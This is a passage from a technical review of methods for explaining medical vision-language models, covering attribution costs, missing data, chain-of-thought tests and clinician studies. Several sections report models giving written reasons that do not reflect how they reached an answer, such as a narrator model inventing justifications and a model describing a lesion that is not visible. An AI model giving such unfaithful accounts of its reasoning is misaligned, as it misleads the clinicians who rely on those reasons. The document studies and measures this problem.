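Developers can also give the model an explicit representation of change. Park, Kim and colleagues, in *MEDIC-AD*, which they presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, added one to the medical model Lingshu-7B:

1. For each film, a module scores how abnormal every image patch looks and multiplies the patch's features by that score. It also produces tokens that summarise the abnormalities.
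2. A second module contrasts the weighted features of the two films and outputs *difference tokens*.
3. The language model receives the image tokens and abnormality tokens of both films, the question and, last, the difference tokens.

On MMXU, a set of multiple-choice questions about pairs of chest X-rays, MEDIC-AD answered 65.5% correctly, compared with 62.0% for Lingshu. MEDIC-AD did better than Lingshu on findings that had worsened or stayed the same, but slightly worse on those that had improved (71.4% against 73.4%). It also had extra training on paired X-rays, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tokens.

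MEDIC-AD draws heatmaps too, but from the abnormality tokens and the features of a single image, not from the difference tokens. Park and colleagues trained the heatmap module to reproduce experts' outlines and tested it on single images. The maps can therefore show where a lesion is, but not how it changed or whether it led to the answer.

A researcher could test whether the answer depends on the difference tokens by calculating them from two copies of today's film and keeping the rest of the input the same. If the answer changes from "worse" to "unchanged", it depended on those tokens. Otherwise, the model may have compared the image tokens directly.

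MEDIC-AD's descriptions of change on films from 300 hospital patients scored 0.020 out of 1 on GREEN, compared with 0.009 for Lingshu. GREEN may not suit short descriptions of change, but these scores hardly support the paper's claim of "robust alignment with expert assessments".

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of a commercial radiology model, describes a simpler approach for subtle changes, in which the system reads each study separately and then compares the readings. A doctor can check this comparison directly. If the readings give the heart's width as 48% of the chest's in March and 55% in April, she can measure both films. Each reading still needs its own explanation, and the comparison misses any change too small to appear in the readings.

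### The cost of explaining a volume

Occlusion requires one model run for every patch it hides, so its running time grows quickly with image size. The table is based on an assumed time of one second per run.

| Input | Image tokens | Time to hide each one |
|---|---|---|
| One X-ray | 256 | 4 minutes |
| CT scan, 85 slices | 21,760 | 6 hours |
| Pathology slide, 100,000 × 80,000 pixels | 2,580,480 | 30 days |

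The first two counts are for MedGemma 1.5. The third is a calculation for an invented slide cut into 10,080 tiles of 896 × 896 pixels. The real times would differ even more, because each run takes longer when the input has more tokens. MedGemma couldn't process the whole slide at once, so software would have to select tiles first. An explanation of the answer then wouldn't cover a tumour in a tile that the software left out.

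Searching in stages takes much less computing time. For the CT scan, the program could first hide blocks of five neighbouring slices, which takes 17 runs. It could then take the block with the largest effect and hide each of the 256 patch positions in turn, across all the slices in that block. The whole search takes 273 runs, or under five minutes. Like single-patch occlusion, it can miss evidence that appears in several blocks.

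The number of steps integrated gradients needs doesn't depend on the number of voxels. Maddox and colleagues' scans had 167 × 212 × 160 voxels, about 5.7 million, and 30 steps were enough for each of their five networks. But each step needs enough memory for the whole volume.

### Lesions smaller than a patch

On a film 35 cm wide, each of MedGemma's patches covers a square about 22 mm wide. A nodule 6 mm across fills only 6% of that square. A map made from image tokens can only colour the whole square or none of it, so it can't distinguish the nodule from the rib beside it.

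The nodule may also be missing from the map if it lies where four patches meet. Hiding any one patch leaves three quarters of the nodule visible, so the answer may barely change and each patch may score near zero. A threshold that keeps only the highest scores then removes all four patches.

Occlusion can use squares smaller than the model's patches. Squares 8 mm wide would need 1,936 positions per slice and about 165,000 for the 85-slice scan, which would take almost two days at one second per run. Overlapping squares would take even longer.

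The first layer in Brain-PACE keeps only the brightest voxel in each 2 × 2 × 2 block, so a single dark voxel among brighter ones never reaches the rest of the network. A map that leaves that voxel blank describes the network correctly, but a doctor could mistake the blank area for a finding that the tissue is normal.

### Tests that nobody ordered

A missing result can be informative, because doctors order tests when they suspect a problem. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in a class with severe disease had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as those in the healthiest class. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of day a doctor orders a test can sometimes predict death better than the result.

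Removal tests are complicated because deleting a test from a patient's record removes both its result and the fact that a doctor ordered it. Suppose the record includes a high BNP, a blood marker of heart failure, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.80. When a researcher replaces the result with "BNP ordered, result pending", the probability falls to 0.65. When she deletes every mention of the test, it falls to 0.50. The result accounts for 0.15 of the drop, and the fact that a doctor ordered the test accounts for another 0.15. If she had only deleted the test, she would have attributed the whole 0.30 to the result.

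In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) measured how much credit explanations give to tests that a model never received. He took complete records from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment and hid every combination of MRI, amyloid PET, spinal fluid tests and genotype. A small transformer predicted whether each person would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. It received the scans as measurements, such as brain volumes, rather than as pixels.

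Across five ways of handling missing values, the hidden tests received 12% to 23% of the total absolute Shapley credit. When all four tests were hidden, they received 28% to 45%. Kamalov calls this *phantom attribution*. Replacing missing values with the average seemed to eliminate it, but only when the Shapley calculation also used the average as its reference. The two values were then identical, so the credit had to be zero. With a sample of real patients as the reference, the same method gave the hidden tests 18% of the credit.

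Kamalov argues that a faithful explanation should give an absent test no credit, because it carries no information about the patient. This is true in his experiment, where he hid the tests himself. It may not be true in a hospital, where a PET scan may be absent because a specialist thought it unnecessary. A model that has learned this pattern uses the absence, and the explanation should show that. An accurate label for that credit would be "no PET scan on record", since "PET" alone would suggest that the model had a result.

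Missing data also affects global explanations. In *ICYM2I*, Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) asked how much a chest X-ray adds to an electrocardiogram in detecting structural heart disease. Only 12.79% of the 98,397 patients had an X-ray, and they weren't a random sample. Choi and colleagues therefore weighted each patient who had an X-ray by 1/*p*, where *p* is the estimated probability that a similar patient has one. For example, if one in ten similar patients has an X-ray, each patient who has one gets a weight of ten.

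The correction reduced the percentage of the total information that only the X-ray provided from about 5% to 1.8%, but the absolute amount was 0.01 both before and after. The percentage fell because the estimate of the information that both tests share rose from 0.10 to 0.48. This increase is surprising because the combined model's AUROC barely changed (0.82 and 0.83). The method also assumes that recorded variables explain who gets an X-ray, which the data can't confirm.

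Old results can also mislead. Pahud de Mortanges and colleagues give the example of CRP, a blood marker of inflammation. A patient could have two normal values several months apart but have had severe pancreatitis in between, when CRP reached 280 mg/L. An explanation that cites "normal CRP" should therefore give the test dates.

### Few reference annotations outside chest X-rays

Testing an explanation often requires an expert's outline of the finding or a realistic edited image, and both are easiest to get for chest X-rays. The films are flat, so a radiologist can box a finding with a few clicks, while a lesion on a CT scan may need an outline on every slice. Three public collections, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and ReXGradient, contain films from about 240,000 patients and provide the hundreds of thousands of examples that an editor such as RadEdit is trained on.

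Expert annotations of paired films are scarce. In *CheXTemporal* (2026), seven radiologists marked findings on pairs of films from 197 patients, with one radiologist per case. They drew no boxes for edema because it has no clear edges. The much larger second part of the dataset has 282,214 labels that MedGemma-27B derived from written reports, so it is less suitable for evaluating MedGemma.

Outlines exist in other fields. Park and colleagues used datasets for brain tumours, the retina and the liver as well as the chest. But such datasets usually cover one organ and lack the notes that a multimodal explanation has to account for.

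Image editors can also work without outlines. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, generated healthy versions of images from three medical datasets and used them as baselines for integrated gradients. One dataset contained pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where disease can appear as a missing pressure wave. An all-zero baseline also has no wave there, so integrated gradients gives that region no credit, much as a black baseline gives no credit to a collapsed lung. The healthy version does have a wave there, so the region gets credit again. They tested this on classifiers, not on models that write text.

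Most of the evidence on heatmaps, MedFocus and sparse features in medical language models therefore applies to chest X-rays. A company that offers the same explanations for skin photographs can't rely on it, because the findings, image sizes and likely shortcuts (such as a ruler beside a mole) are different. The company could start with a small test on 100 images in which the finding has been outlined. If the heatmap marks the right place in 60 of them, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to reject a poor method.

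### When the hospital changes

A global explanation summarises a model's behaviour on a particular set of patients, so it can change even when the model doesn't. Suppose the note determines 60% of the model's answers when it mentions heart failure and 10% when it doesn't. The note then determines 35% of all answers in a hospital where half of the notes mention heart failure, but 15% in a hospital where a tenth of them do.

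A hospital's template for clinical notes can change what a feature responds to. If the template prints "Heart failure: yes/no" in every note, a feature that detects the words "heart failure" will be active for every patient and won't separate those who have it from those who don't. Scanners can affect image features in a similar way, for instance if one hospital's software sharpens the edges of the heart.

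The meaning of a laboratory test also depends on where it was ordered. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* notes that first-line care produces many normal values from a limited set of tests, while specialists in academic hospitals order a wider range and get more abnormal values. A test order is therefore weaker evidence of disease in first-line care than in an academic hospital. *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records* points out that patients may also receive care in several places, so a test missing from one hospital's records may exist in another's.

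The accuracy of heatmaps varies between data sources. In *CheXTemporal*, the highest point of the best model's heatmap fell inside the radiologist's box in 43% of cases from MIMIC-CXR, 27% from CheXpert and 9% from ReXGradient. All six models did best on MIMIC-CXR, which resembles the training data of several of them. However, only 119 of the 1,787 examples came from ReXGradient, and differences in the findings or the size of the boxes could explain part of the gap.

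The evidence on internal features is less direct. Steering RadVLM gave mixed results, which suggests that the benefit of an intervention may not carry over between datasets. MedGemma 1.5 was about equally sensitive to rewording on films from three countries. Neither result shows whether a feature named "enlarged heart" at one hospital means the same thing at another.

A hospital could check this by using its own films and notes to retest whether the feature matches its name and affects the model's answer. If the feature no longer follows heart size but changing it still changes the answer, it needs a new name. If it still follows heart size but no longer affects the answer, the name is right, but the model relies on something else at that hospital.

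Pooling explanations from several hospitals requires a similar check. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) considers sites that record different variables. Filling in the missing variables before calculating Shapley values produced squared errors up to 3.1 times as large as those of methods that don't fill them in. The paper's method, FUSHAP, first screens out sites whose data are incompatible with the rest, then uses incomplete sites only to make the estimates more precise.

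## Assembling the parts into one explanation of a case

For a single answer, a researcher can measure how much the film and the note contributed, test which region mattered and look up which internal features were active. These results don't automatically form one explanation, because the region, the feature and the answer may have little to do with each other. Whether anyone would notice depends on how the researcher combines the results.

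### Three ways to combine explanations

The simplest way to combine local and global explanations is to show them side by side, such as a heatmap for this patient next to a list of what the model's features usually respond to. A doctor may notice if the two contradict each other. But even if both are correct, the display can't show whether a feature on the list responded to the highlighted region or affected this answer.

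Averaging local scores over many patients produces a global summary, which can establish how often or how strongly the model relied on a region in that group. Averaging reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose a heatmap method tends to highlight the middle of every film, where the heart is. Averaging 400 maps makes the random errors about 20 times smaller but leaves this tendency unchanged, so the summary would show reliance on the heart, with little random error, even if the model ignored the heart. The average also cannot establish with certainty which regions the model will rely on for the next patient.

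If the global and local explanations use the same numbered features, a researcher can check whether a region activates a feature, whether that feature changes the answer, and whether its name fits the patient. These tests can establish part of what the model computed from the region, within the limits of the feature dictionary. The two explanations can also share named regions, as in MedFocus, but these only identify where the evidence was.

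Nobody seems to have published a complete system of this last kind for a medical multimodal LLM. Three recent pipelines show how much the other two approaches can do.

### Pipelines in which one model explains another

Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *MedXplain-VQA*, built a side-by-side system for questions about microscope images of tissue:

1. A fine-tuned BLIP model, an older vision-language model, gives a first answer.
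2. Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrites the question in more detailed medical language.
3. Grad-CAM draws a heatmap from BLIP's vision encoder, and the program puts boxes around up to five bright regions.
4. The program generates six reasoning steps, from visual observation to clinical conclusion.
5. Gemini 1.5 Flash receives the image and all of these results, and writes the final answer and explanation.

The heatmap therefore explains BLIP's answer, while the doctor reads Gemini's. Gemini can replace BLIP's answer with a different one, in which case the heatmap explains an answer that the doctor never sees.

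Nguyen and colleagues compared five versions of the system on 100 questions each. In their overall score, medical terminology and coherence count for 25% each, clinical structure for 20%, and "attention quality" and the system's confidence in its reasoning for 15% each. The score rose from 0.378 for the basic version to 0.683 for the best one. But the basic version has no heatmap or reasoning steps, so it scored zero on attention quality and confidence, which account for 0.277 of the 0.305 gain. Adding the reasoning steps to the version with boxes lowered the combined score for terminology, structure and coherence from 0.424 to 0.406, and the overall score rose only because the system now had a confidence value to report.

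None of these items measures faithfulness, although the paper warns that attention maps can be plausible without being faithful. No doctors assessed the explanations either. A simple test would be to give Gemini the heatmap from a different image. If it wrote the same explanation, that would mean the heatmap had no influence on the text.

Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, separated the classifier from the language model more fully. Their classifier sorts brain MRI images into three types of tumour with an accuracy of 0.96. A program outlines the area highlighted in the classifier's heatmap, looks up that area in a brain atlas, and saves the predicted tumour type and the names of the brain regions in a file. A language model then writes a report from that file without receiving the scan.

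The program's outline of the tumour is an unreliable basis for the report. For each test image, the program chose the heatmap threshold that gave the closest match to an expert's outline. A new patient has no expert outline, and even with this help the best method's average IoU was only 0.259. The program also resizes the atlas to fit the scan without aligning it to the patient's anatomy. The atlas covers only the cortex, so it has no label for the pituitary gland, although pituitary tumours make up 1,924 of the 4,834 images.

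In the sample report, the language model wrote that the highlighted areas near the brain's surface and its membranes supported a diagnosis of meningioma. The file format has no field for the membranes, so this statement presumably came from the model's general knowledge of meningiomas. A second model that describes a heatmap has no access to the computation that produced the first model's answer, so it can only suggest a reason that fits that answer. Changing the tumour type in the file but not the regions would show how readily the second model generates a reason for a different diagnosis.

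Nguezet and colleagues scored the reports for vocabulary, readability and coherence. They did not measure faithfulness, and no radiologists reviewed the reports. The most readable reports scored 18.85 on a scale where, according to the paper, professional texts typically score 60 to 70.

### Averaging explanations in MedExplainer

*MedExplainer* (Xu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) explains the vision-language model directly. It divides an image into 100 to 150 regions and makes 1,000 copies, each with 30% of the regions masked. For each copy, the model computes the probability that the image matches a description of the disease. *MedExplainer* then fits 50 small decision trees that predict these probabilities from the masks, and ranks the regions by how much they improve the trees' predictions. The ranking doesn't show whether a region supports the diagnosis or counts against it.

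The method needs only the model's written replies, so it works on closed models. However, the probability the model writes in its reply may differ from the probability it assigns to "Yes" when it answers.

Of the three pipelines, only this one reports something close to a measure of faithfulness. For MedGemma-4B, the trees' adjusted *R*² was 0.93 on a collection of radiology images and 0.96 on breast ultrasound. The trees reproduce the model's replies well, but this score was calculated on the same masked copies that the trees learned from. A better test would score the trees on new masks, then compare the effect of covering the top-ranked regions with that of covering other regions of the same size.

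One of the reported improvements is also hard to explain. Xu and colleagues weight each masked copy by how much of the image remains visible, and they report that adding this step raised stability from 0.76 to 0.96. But every copy keeps about 70% of its regions, so they all get the same weight, exp(0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 1.09, and the step as the paper describes it can't change the trees.

The global result is a single number. The program calculates the fraction of top-ranked regions in each image that an expert also selected, then discards the highest and lowest fractions and averages the rest. MedGemma scored 0.94 and 0.97 on the two datasets. A global explanation should show which findings the model relies on in general, but this score only measures plausibility, meaning agreement with experts.

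Discarding the extremes can also hide the most important failures. Suppose the regions match the expert's completely for 90 patients and not at all for the other 10. The ordinary average is 0.90. If the program drops the highest and lowest tenth of the scores, the average rises to 1.00 and leaves out the ten patients whose explanations most need checking.

### What a written reason can explain

A multimodal LLM can also write its own reasons, which avoids the problem of a separate narrator. Reasoning that it writes before its answer, called chain of thought, becomes part of the input to the answer and can influence it, but reasoning that it writes afterwards cannot.

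A chain of thought can explain an answer about a film only if the evidence in the film shapes the reasoning and the reasoning shapes the answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026) tested the second condition in LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, with 1,000 questions from VQA-RAD for each model.

1. The model writes its reasoning and answers the question.
2. GPT-4o-mini changes one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as "enlarged" to "normal", and states which answer the new text implies.
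3. The medical model receives the same image and question with the edited reasoning. In one version of the test, the text appears in the prompt as evidence. In the other, it appears as the start of the model's own reply, and the model only has to add the answer.

The table shows how often the answer to a yes-or-no or forced-choice question became the one that the edited text implied.

| Edited reasoning | LLaVA-Med (%) | MedGemma (%) |
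|---|---|---|
| Presented as evidence | 33.3 | 55.9 |
| Placed in the model's own reply | 73.5 | 61.6 |
| Own reply, presence of a finding changed | 86.0 | 74.3 |
| Own reply, left or right changed | 17.2 | 47.4 |

Harmless rewording in the model's own reply changed only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's, so the clinical content matters. The low figures for left and right come from 29 and 38 questions, but they are worrying because confusing them can lead to an operation on the wrong side.

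These results are weaker evidence of a reasoning process than they may seem. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged 10.7 words, and one example is "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, this sentence already answers it, and a model that follows an edited version may be copying the answer. The program also accepted replies in which it had to separate the justification from the answer, so some of the justifications may have come after the answer.

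An answer that doesn't follow the edited text can also be a good sign, because the model may have compared a false statement with the film and rejected it. In the version that presents the text as evidence, the share of MedGemma's answers that changed rose from 55.9% to 68.3% when Bhowal and Mahanta replaced the film with a grey image. The film had apparently kept some answers from changing.

### Whether the reasons depend on the image

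The link from film to reasoning looks less reliable. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) describes a case where MedGemma mistook sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, for a common skin cancer and described a "pearly or waxy" lesion that wasn't visible. When the lesion in a photograph of a melanoma was masked, MedGemma gave a generic reason for diagnosing the same common cancer. With a prompt intended to make it describe the image before diagnosing, the model declined to answer on 72% of 200 masked images, up from 12%. This is an improvement if the model still diagnoses visible lesions.

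Agreement between a model's reason and its answer is weak evidence that either is right. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore et al., 2026) tested four models on grading mammograms with BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to report how suspicious a mammogram looks. The models gave an answer, a confidence score for each option and then a one-sentence reason. On one dataset, among the cases the researchers could score, the answer and reason were both wrong in 56% for MedGemma and in 83% to 92% for the other three models. Fewer than 5% of cases had a wrong answer with a correct reason.

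A model can score higher on accuracy than another while giving a worse explanation. For one mammogram, the correct grade was 0, which means the patient needs more imaging. InternVL3 chose 0 but described the breast as normal, which contradicts the grade. MedGemma also described it as normal and chose 1, the grade for a normal mammogram. Only InternVL3's answer was scored as correct, although only MedGemma's followed from its description.

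Confidence is no better as a check. Nam and colleagues found that it didn't fall when they changed or removed the mammogram. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated confidence from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and found an average of about 0.79 with no image or a black one, and 0.90 with a random medical image.

Some evaluations use "faithful" differently. *Journey Before Destination* (2025), a study of general-purpose models, calls a step faithful if it describes the image correctly. This is worth checking, but a correct description need not have affected the answer. Training can connect the reasoning more closely to the image. *S-Chain* (2025) links the reasoning steps of medical models to marked image regions, but reports that models trained with text alone often named the anatomy and gave little attention to the box coordinates. The link therefore still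 needs to be tested on the image itself.

For a full report, CLEAR disrupts the region behind each phrase and combines two signs. One is the change in the phrase when the model writes the report again, and the other is the change in how well the phrase matches the image. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* treats neither as decisive.

### A case where the parts agree

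This example applies these tests together to the running case, using invented numbers. Patient A is the patient with the heart failure note. Patient B has a similar note and a slightly blurred film. Both hearts are enlarged, and the model answers "Yes" with a probability of 0.80 for both. Both heatmaps highlight the heart, and when asked for a reason, the model writes "The heart is wider than half the chest" each time.

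| Test | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" with film and note | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Note only | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Film only | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Heart covered | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Other regions covered, on average | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Heart made smaller | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| "Heart failure" deleted from the note | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Activation of the "enlarged heart" feature | 12 | 12 |
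| Activation with a smaller heart | 3 | 12 |
| Activation without "heart failure" in the note | 11 | 3 |

For Patient A, the film again gets 43% of the credit and the note 57%. Covering the heart lowers the probability far more than covering other regions of the same size. Editing the film to shrink the heart has the same effect, but editing out the surgical wires in front of it leaves the probability at 0.79. The model therefore responded to the heart's size and not to the wires. With a small heart, the probability is lower than with the note alone, which makes sense because such a film contradicts the note.

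The next step is to connect the region to the model's features. As in the earlier test, the activation of the "enlarged heart" feature falls when the heart shrinks, and this fall accounts for 45% of the effect of heart size on the answer. Changes of the same length along random directions have almost no effect.

The feature's global meaning comes from earlier tests on 300 patients whose notes mentioned heart failure. In 240 of them (80%), its activation fell by more than half when the researcher made the heart smaller in the image. In 45 (15%), it fell that much only when the researcher deleted the words "heart failure" from the notes, and in the other 15 neither change had much effect. Patient A belongs to the group of 240, so the name "enlarged heart" fits this case.

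The five most similar films come from patients with confirmed diagnoses, and four of those patients had enlarged hearts. This supports the model's answer but not the explanation of it, because the model never received those films. To get a written reason, the researcher asks the model to reason before it answers. Given the film with the smaller heart, the model writes that the heart is normal in size, so its written reason changes with the film.

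The parts agree, and the explanation can be short: "The heart's size on this film and the words 'heart failure' in the note both supported the answer. Either input alone would probably have led to 'Yes'. A feature that usually follows heart size carried just under half of the effect of the heart's size." The tests didn't identify how the rest of that effect reached the answer. Software could insert the measured values into a fixed template, which avoids adding a language model that might invent a more appealing explanation.

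### The heatmap shows the heart, but the note decides

Patient B's heatmap, list of active features and written reason look the same as Patient A's. Four of her five most similar films also show enlarged hearts. A side-by-side display would therefore give the doctor two equally convincing explanations.

The four probabilities without edits already reveal the difference. For Patient B, the Shapley values are

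- text = ½ [(0.78 − 0.10) + (0.80 − 0.15)] = 0.665;
- image = ½ [(0.15 − 0.10) + (0.80 − 0.78)] = 0.035.

The film gets only 5% of the credit, but the heatmap doesn't show this because its colours are rescaled. Covering the heart has no more effect than covering another region, and shrinking the heart changes almost nothing.

The feature's name is also misleading for this patient, because its activation follows the note instead of the heart's size. The feature does affect the answer, since lowering it directly reduces the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No" from 1.4 to 0.4. In the earlier tests, the feature's activation also depended on the note for 15% of patients.

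The written reason also fails on the film with the smaller heart, where the model still writes that the heart is wider than half the chest. If the researcher changes this sentence to "The heart is normal in size" and lets the model continue, the answer changes to "No" for both patients. This test checks whether the reasoning affects the answer, so it can't distinguish the two cases, which differ in where the reasoning came from.

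The correct explanation for Patient B is "The answer depended on the words 'heart failure' in the note, and the film contributed very little." The answer is right, but the model would probably have given it even if her heart had been normal. The doctor should assess the film herself.

Averaging the checks into one score would hide this. Suppose both patients score 0.9 for the heatmap's overlap with the heart, 0.9 for the coherence of the reason and 0.8 for the similar cases. With the image shares included, the average is 0.76 for Patient A (image share 0.43) and 0.66 for Patient B (image share 0.05), and both look acceptable. Instead, when a causal test fails, the claim it was meant to support should be removed from the explanation.

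A hospital can measure how often its model behaves as it did for Patient B by testing it on films paired with notes that contradict them. *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (2026) pairs 257 normal chest X-rays with abnormal reports and 481 abnormal X-rays with normal ones. The model is asked whether the image supports the report, and then for a reason. In *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), Claude 3.5 detected 35.0% of such mismatches between images and clinical text, and GPT-4o detected 8.8%. Those models are now old, so a hospital would need to test the one it uses.

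### What each part needs

The run counts below are rough estimates based on the steps of each method. Work that researchers do once for the whole model is in a separate column.

| Part | Access needed | Runs for one answer | Work done once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modality share for film and note | Output probabilities | 4 | None |
| Region test with controls | Output probabilities | 10–30 | None |
| Occlusion map with 256 patches | Output probabilities | 257 | None |
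| Decision trees on masked images | Written replies | About 1,000 | None |
| Edited films | Output probabilities | 1 per edit | Training an image editor |
| Attention map | Attention weights | 1 | None |
| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients | 1, with gradients | None |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20–300, with gradients | None |
| Similar cases | Activations | 1 | 1 run per reference case |
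| Active features | Activations | 1 | Training a dictionary, and thousands of runs to name features |
| Test of one feature | Permission to change activations | 2–10, with controls | The same dictionary |
| Attribution graph | Activations and gradients | 1, plus a gradient calculation for each traced node | Training transcoders for every layer |
| Influential training cases | Gradients, saved checkpoints and training data | 1, with gradients | 1 gradient per training case and checkpoint |
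| Test of written reasoning | Written replies, and control over the start of the reply for the stronger version | 13 in the full set of Bhowal and Mahanta | None |

The tests for Patient A need about 30 runs, excluding the heatmap and the one-off work. At one second per run, this would take half a minute. The dictionary, the names of its features and the image editor take the most work, but they can be reused for every later patient. An attribution graph could show in more detail how the model gets from the film to the answer, but each graph takes so long to build that it would suit investigations of errors better than routine use.

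With a closed model, a hospital can't use attention maps, gradients, internal features, activation patching or attribution graphs, and it can't find influential training cases. It can retrieve similar cases only by using vectors from another model, and those cases show which films that other model represents similarly. The stronger test of written reasoning also normally needs open weights, unless the service lets users write the start of the model's reply.

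The hospital can still compare the film with the note, cover regions and edit films. It can average the results or use the same named regions for one patient and for many. It can't use a shared set of internal features, so it could find that Patient B's answer came from the note but not that the note had activated the "enlarged heart" feature.

If the service returns only text, the hospital can estimate a probability by asking the same question repeatedly with random sampling switched on. With 100 repetitions, a probability of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.04. This is precise enough to detect the fall to 0.35 when the heart disappears, but not a fall to 0.76. The repetitions also increase the number of runs from 30 to 3,000.

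Running the internal tests on an open model that gives the same answer doesn't solve the problem. One model gave the same answer for Patients A and B for different reasons, so two models could easily do so too.

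## What clinicians do with combined explanations

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still not help the doctor who reads it. The model's answer for Patient B came from the referral note, so the correct explanation is useful only if it makes the doctor check the film herself. Testing whether doctors do this requires experiments with people.

Such experiments can measure whether clinicians like an explanation, trust the system more, and make better decisions, and the results often differ across these three outcomes. The available experiments used simpler explanations than the one for Patient B, mostly heatmaps, boxes, written reasons and mock-ups.

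### What clinicians like

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 people to rate explanations of chest X-ray diagnoses on a scale of 1 to 5. Most were doctors, but 15% were medical students and only about four worked in radiology. The table shows five of the nine options.

| Explanation | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
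|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box and written report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| None | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |

Participants rated heatmaps below no explanation in three of the four columns. With the popular combination of a box and a report, 32% of their diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Across all methods, half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses. However, each method came with only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis, so differences between the films may explain some of the differences between methods.

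*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026) compared local and global explanations. Ten experienced radiologists staged lung cancers, classifying how far each one had spread. They gave their own answer, then saw a mock AI recommendation and then an explanation, and could revise their answer after each step. The local explanation was a heatmap. The global ones were a plot of the concepts the system had supposedly learned and a decision tree of its staging rules.

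The radiologists said they would be more willing to adopt a system with any of these explanations than one with none. Median ratings were 5.0 for the heatmap, 4.5 for the concept plot and 4.0 for the decision tree, where 3 meant no difference. Six radiologists ranked the heatmap first. But in about 30 cases, only one staging decision changed after an explanation. The study also counted an explanation as useful if its ratings were significantly above 1, the lowest possible score, which is an easy test to pass.

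The concept plot was the least popular explanation, although it showed that the mock system relied on an oversimplified rule, the distance from the main tumour. Participants often blamed such faults on the explanation instead of the system. A developer who kept only the explanations that users liked could therefore remove the one that exposed the fault.

Clinicians can also be right to dislike an explanation. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, showed seven radiologists five heatmaps from a classifier for a muscle disease. None of the seven agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. Blurring the highlighted areas also had almost the same average effect on the classifier as blurring the least important ones, so the maps did poorly on faithfulness too. (The "global" and "local" parts of this model are two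 networks that extract coarse and fine image features, not two kinds of explanation.)

### What changes trust

Explanations don't reliably increase trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a 2024 systematic review, covered seven studies of medical imaging. Four linked explanations to higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive.

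Overlap between a clinician's reasons and the system's stated reasons has at most a small effect on the clinician's trust. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found a positive correlation of 0.087 between overlap and trust, using only the images on which the clinician and the system had reached the same diagnosis.

Higher accuracy can also come with lower trust. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports improved accuracy, but participants gave the AI an average trust rating of 4.62 when it showed how much each symptom contributed, compared with 4.95 for the Centor score, a standard checklist. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the AI displays, so the explanation may have had little to do with the lower trust.

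Trust measured in a single session may not last either. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026) cites research showing that trust in automated systems falls quickly after errors and is hard to restore. Trust ratings also don't measure what matters for patients, which is whether clinicians accept the system's correct answers and reject its wrong ones.

### How over-reliance cancels a benefit

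Over-reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong. *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023) provided an early sign that written explanations could encourage this. Three doctors agreed with given diagnoses significantly more often after reading a language model's explanation, although 5% to 30% of the model's outputs contained potential errors. The extra agreement is an improvement only if it is mostly with correct diagnoses.

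Suppose doctors answer 100 yes-or-no questions with a model's help. A decision is right if the doctor accepts a correct answer from the model or rejects a wrong one. The table compares two invented explanations with no explanation.

| Explanation | Correct advice accepted (%) | Wrong advice accepted (%) | Right decisions if the model is right in 80 cases | Right decisions if the model is right in 60 cases |
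|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 40 | 84 | 78 |
| Persuasive | 95 | 60 | 84 | 73 |
| Reveals errors | 90 | 20 | 88 | 86 |

With the better model, the persuasive explanation adds four right decisions where the advice is correct and removes four where it is wrong, so accuracy stays at 84%. With the weaker model, the same explanation costs five right decisions. In general, if acceptance of correct advice rises by *a* and acceptance of wrong advice by *b*, accuracy changes by

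*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*,

where *p* is the model's accuracy. A persuasive explanation can therefore help at one hospital and do harm at another where the model is less accurate.

Accuracy can also stay the same while the kinds of error change. If the correct advice is mostly "No" and the wrong advice mostly misses disease, the persuasive explanation would prevent some false alarms but cause more missed diagnoses.

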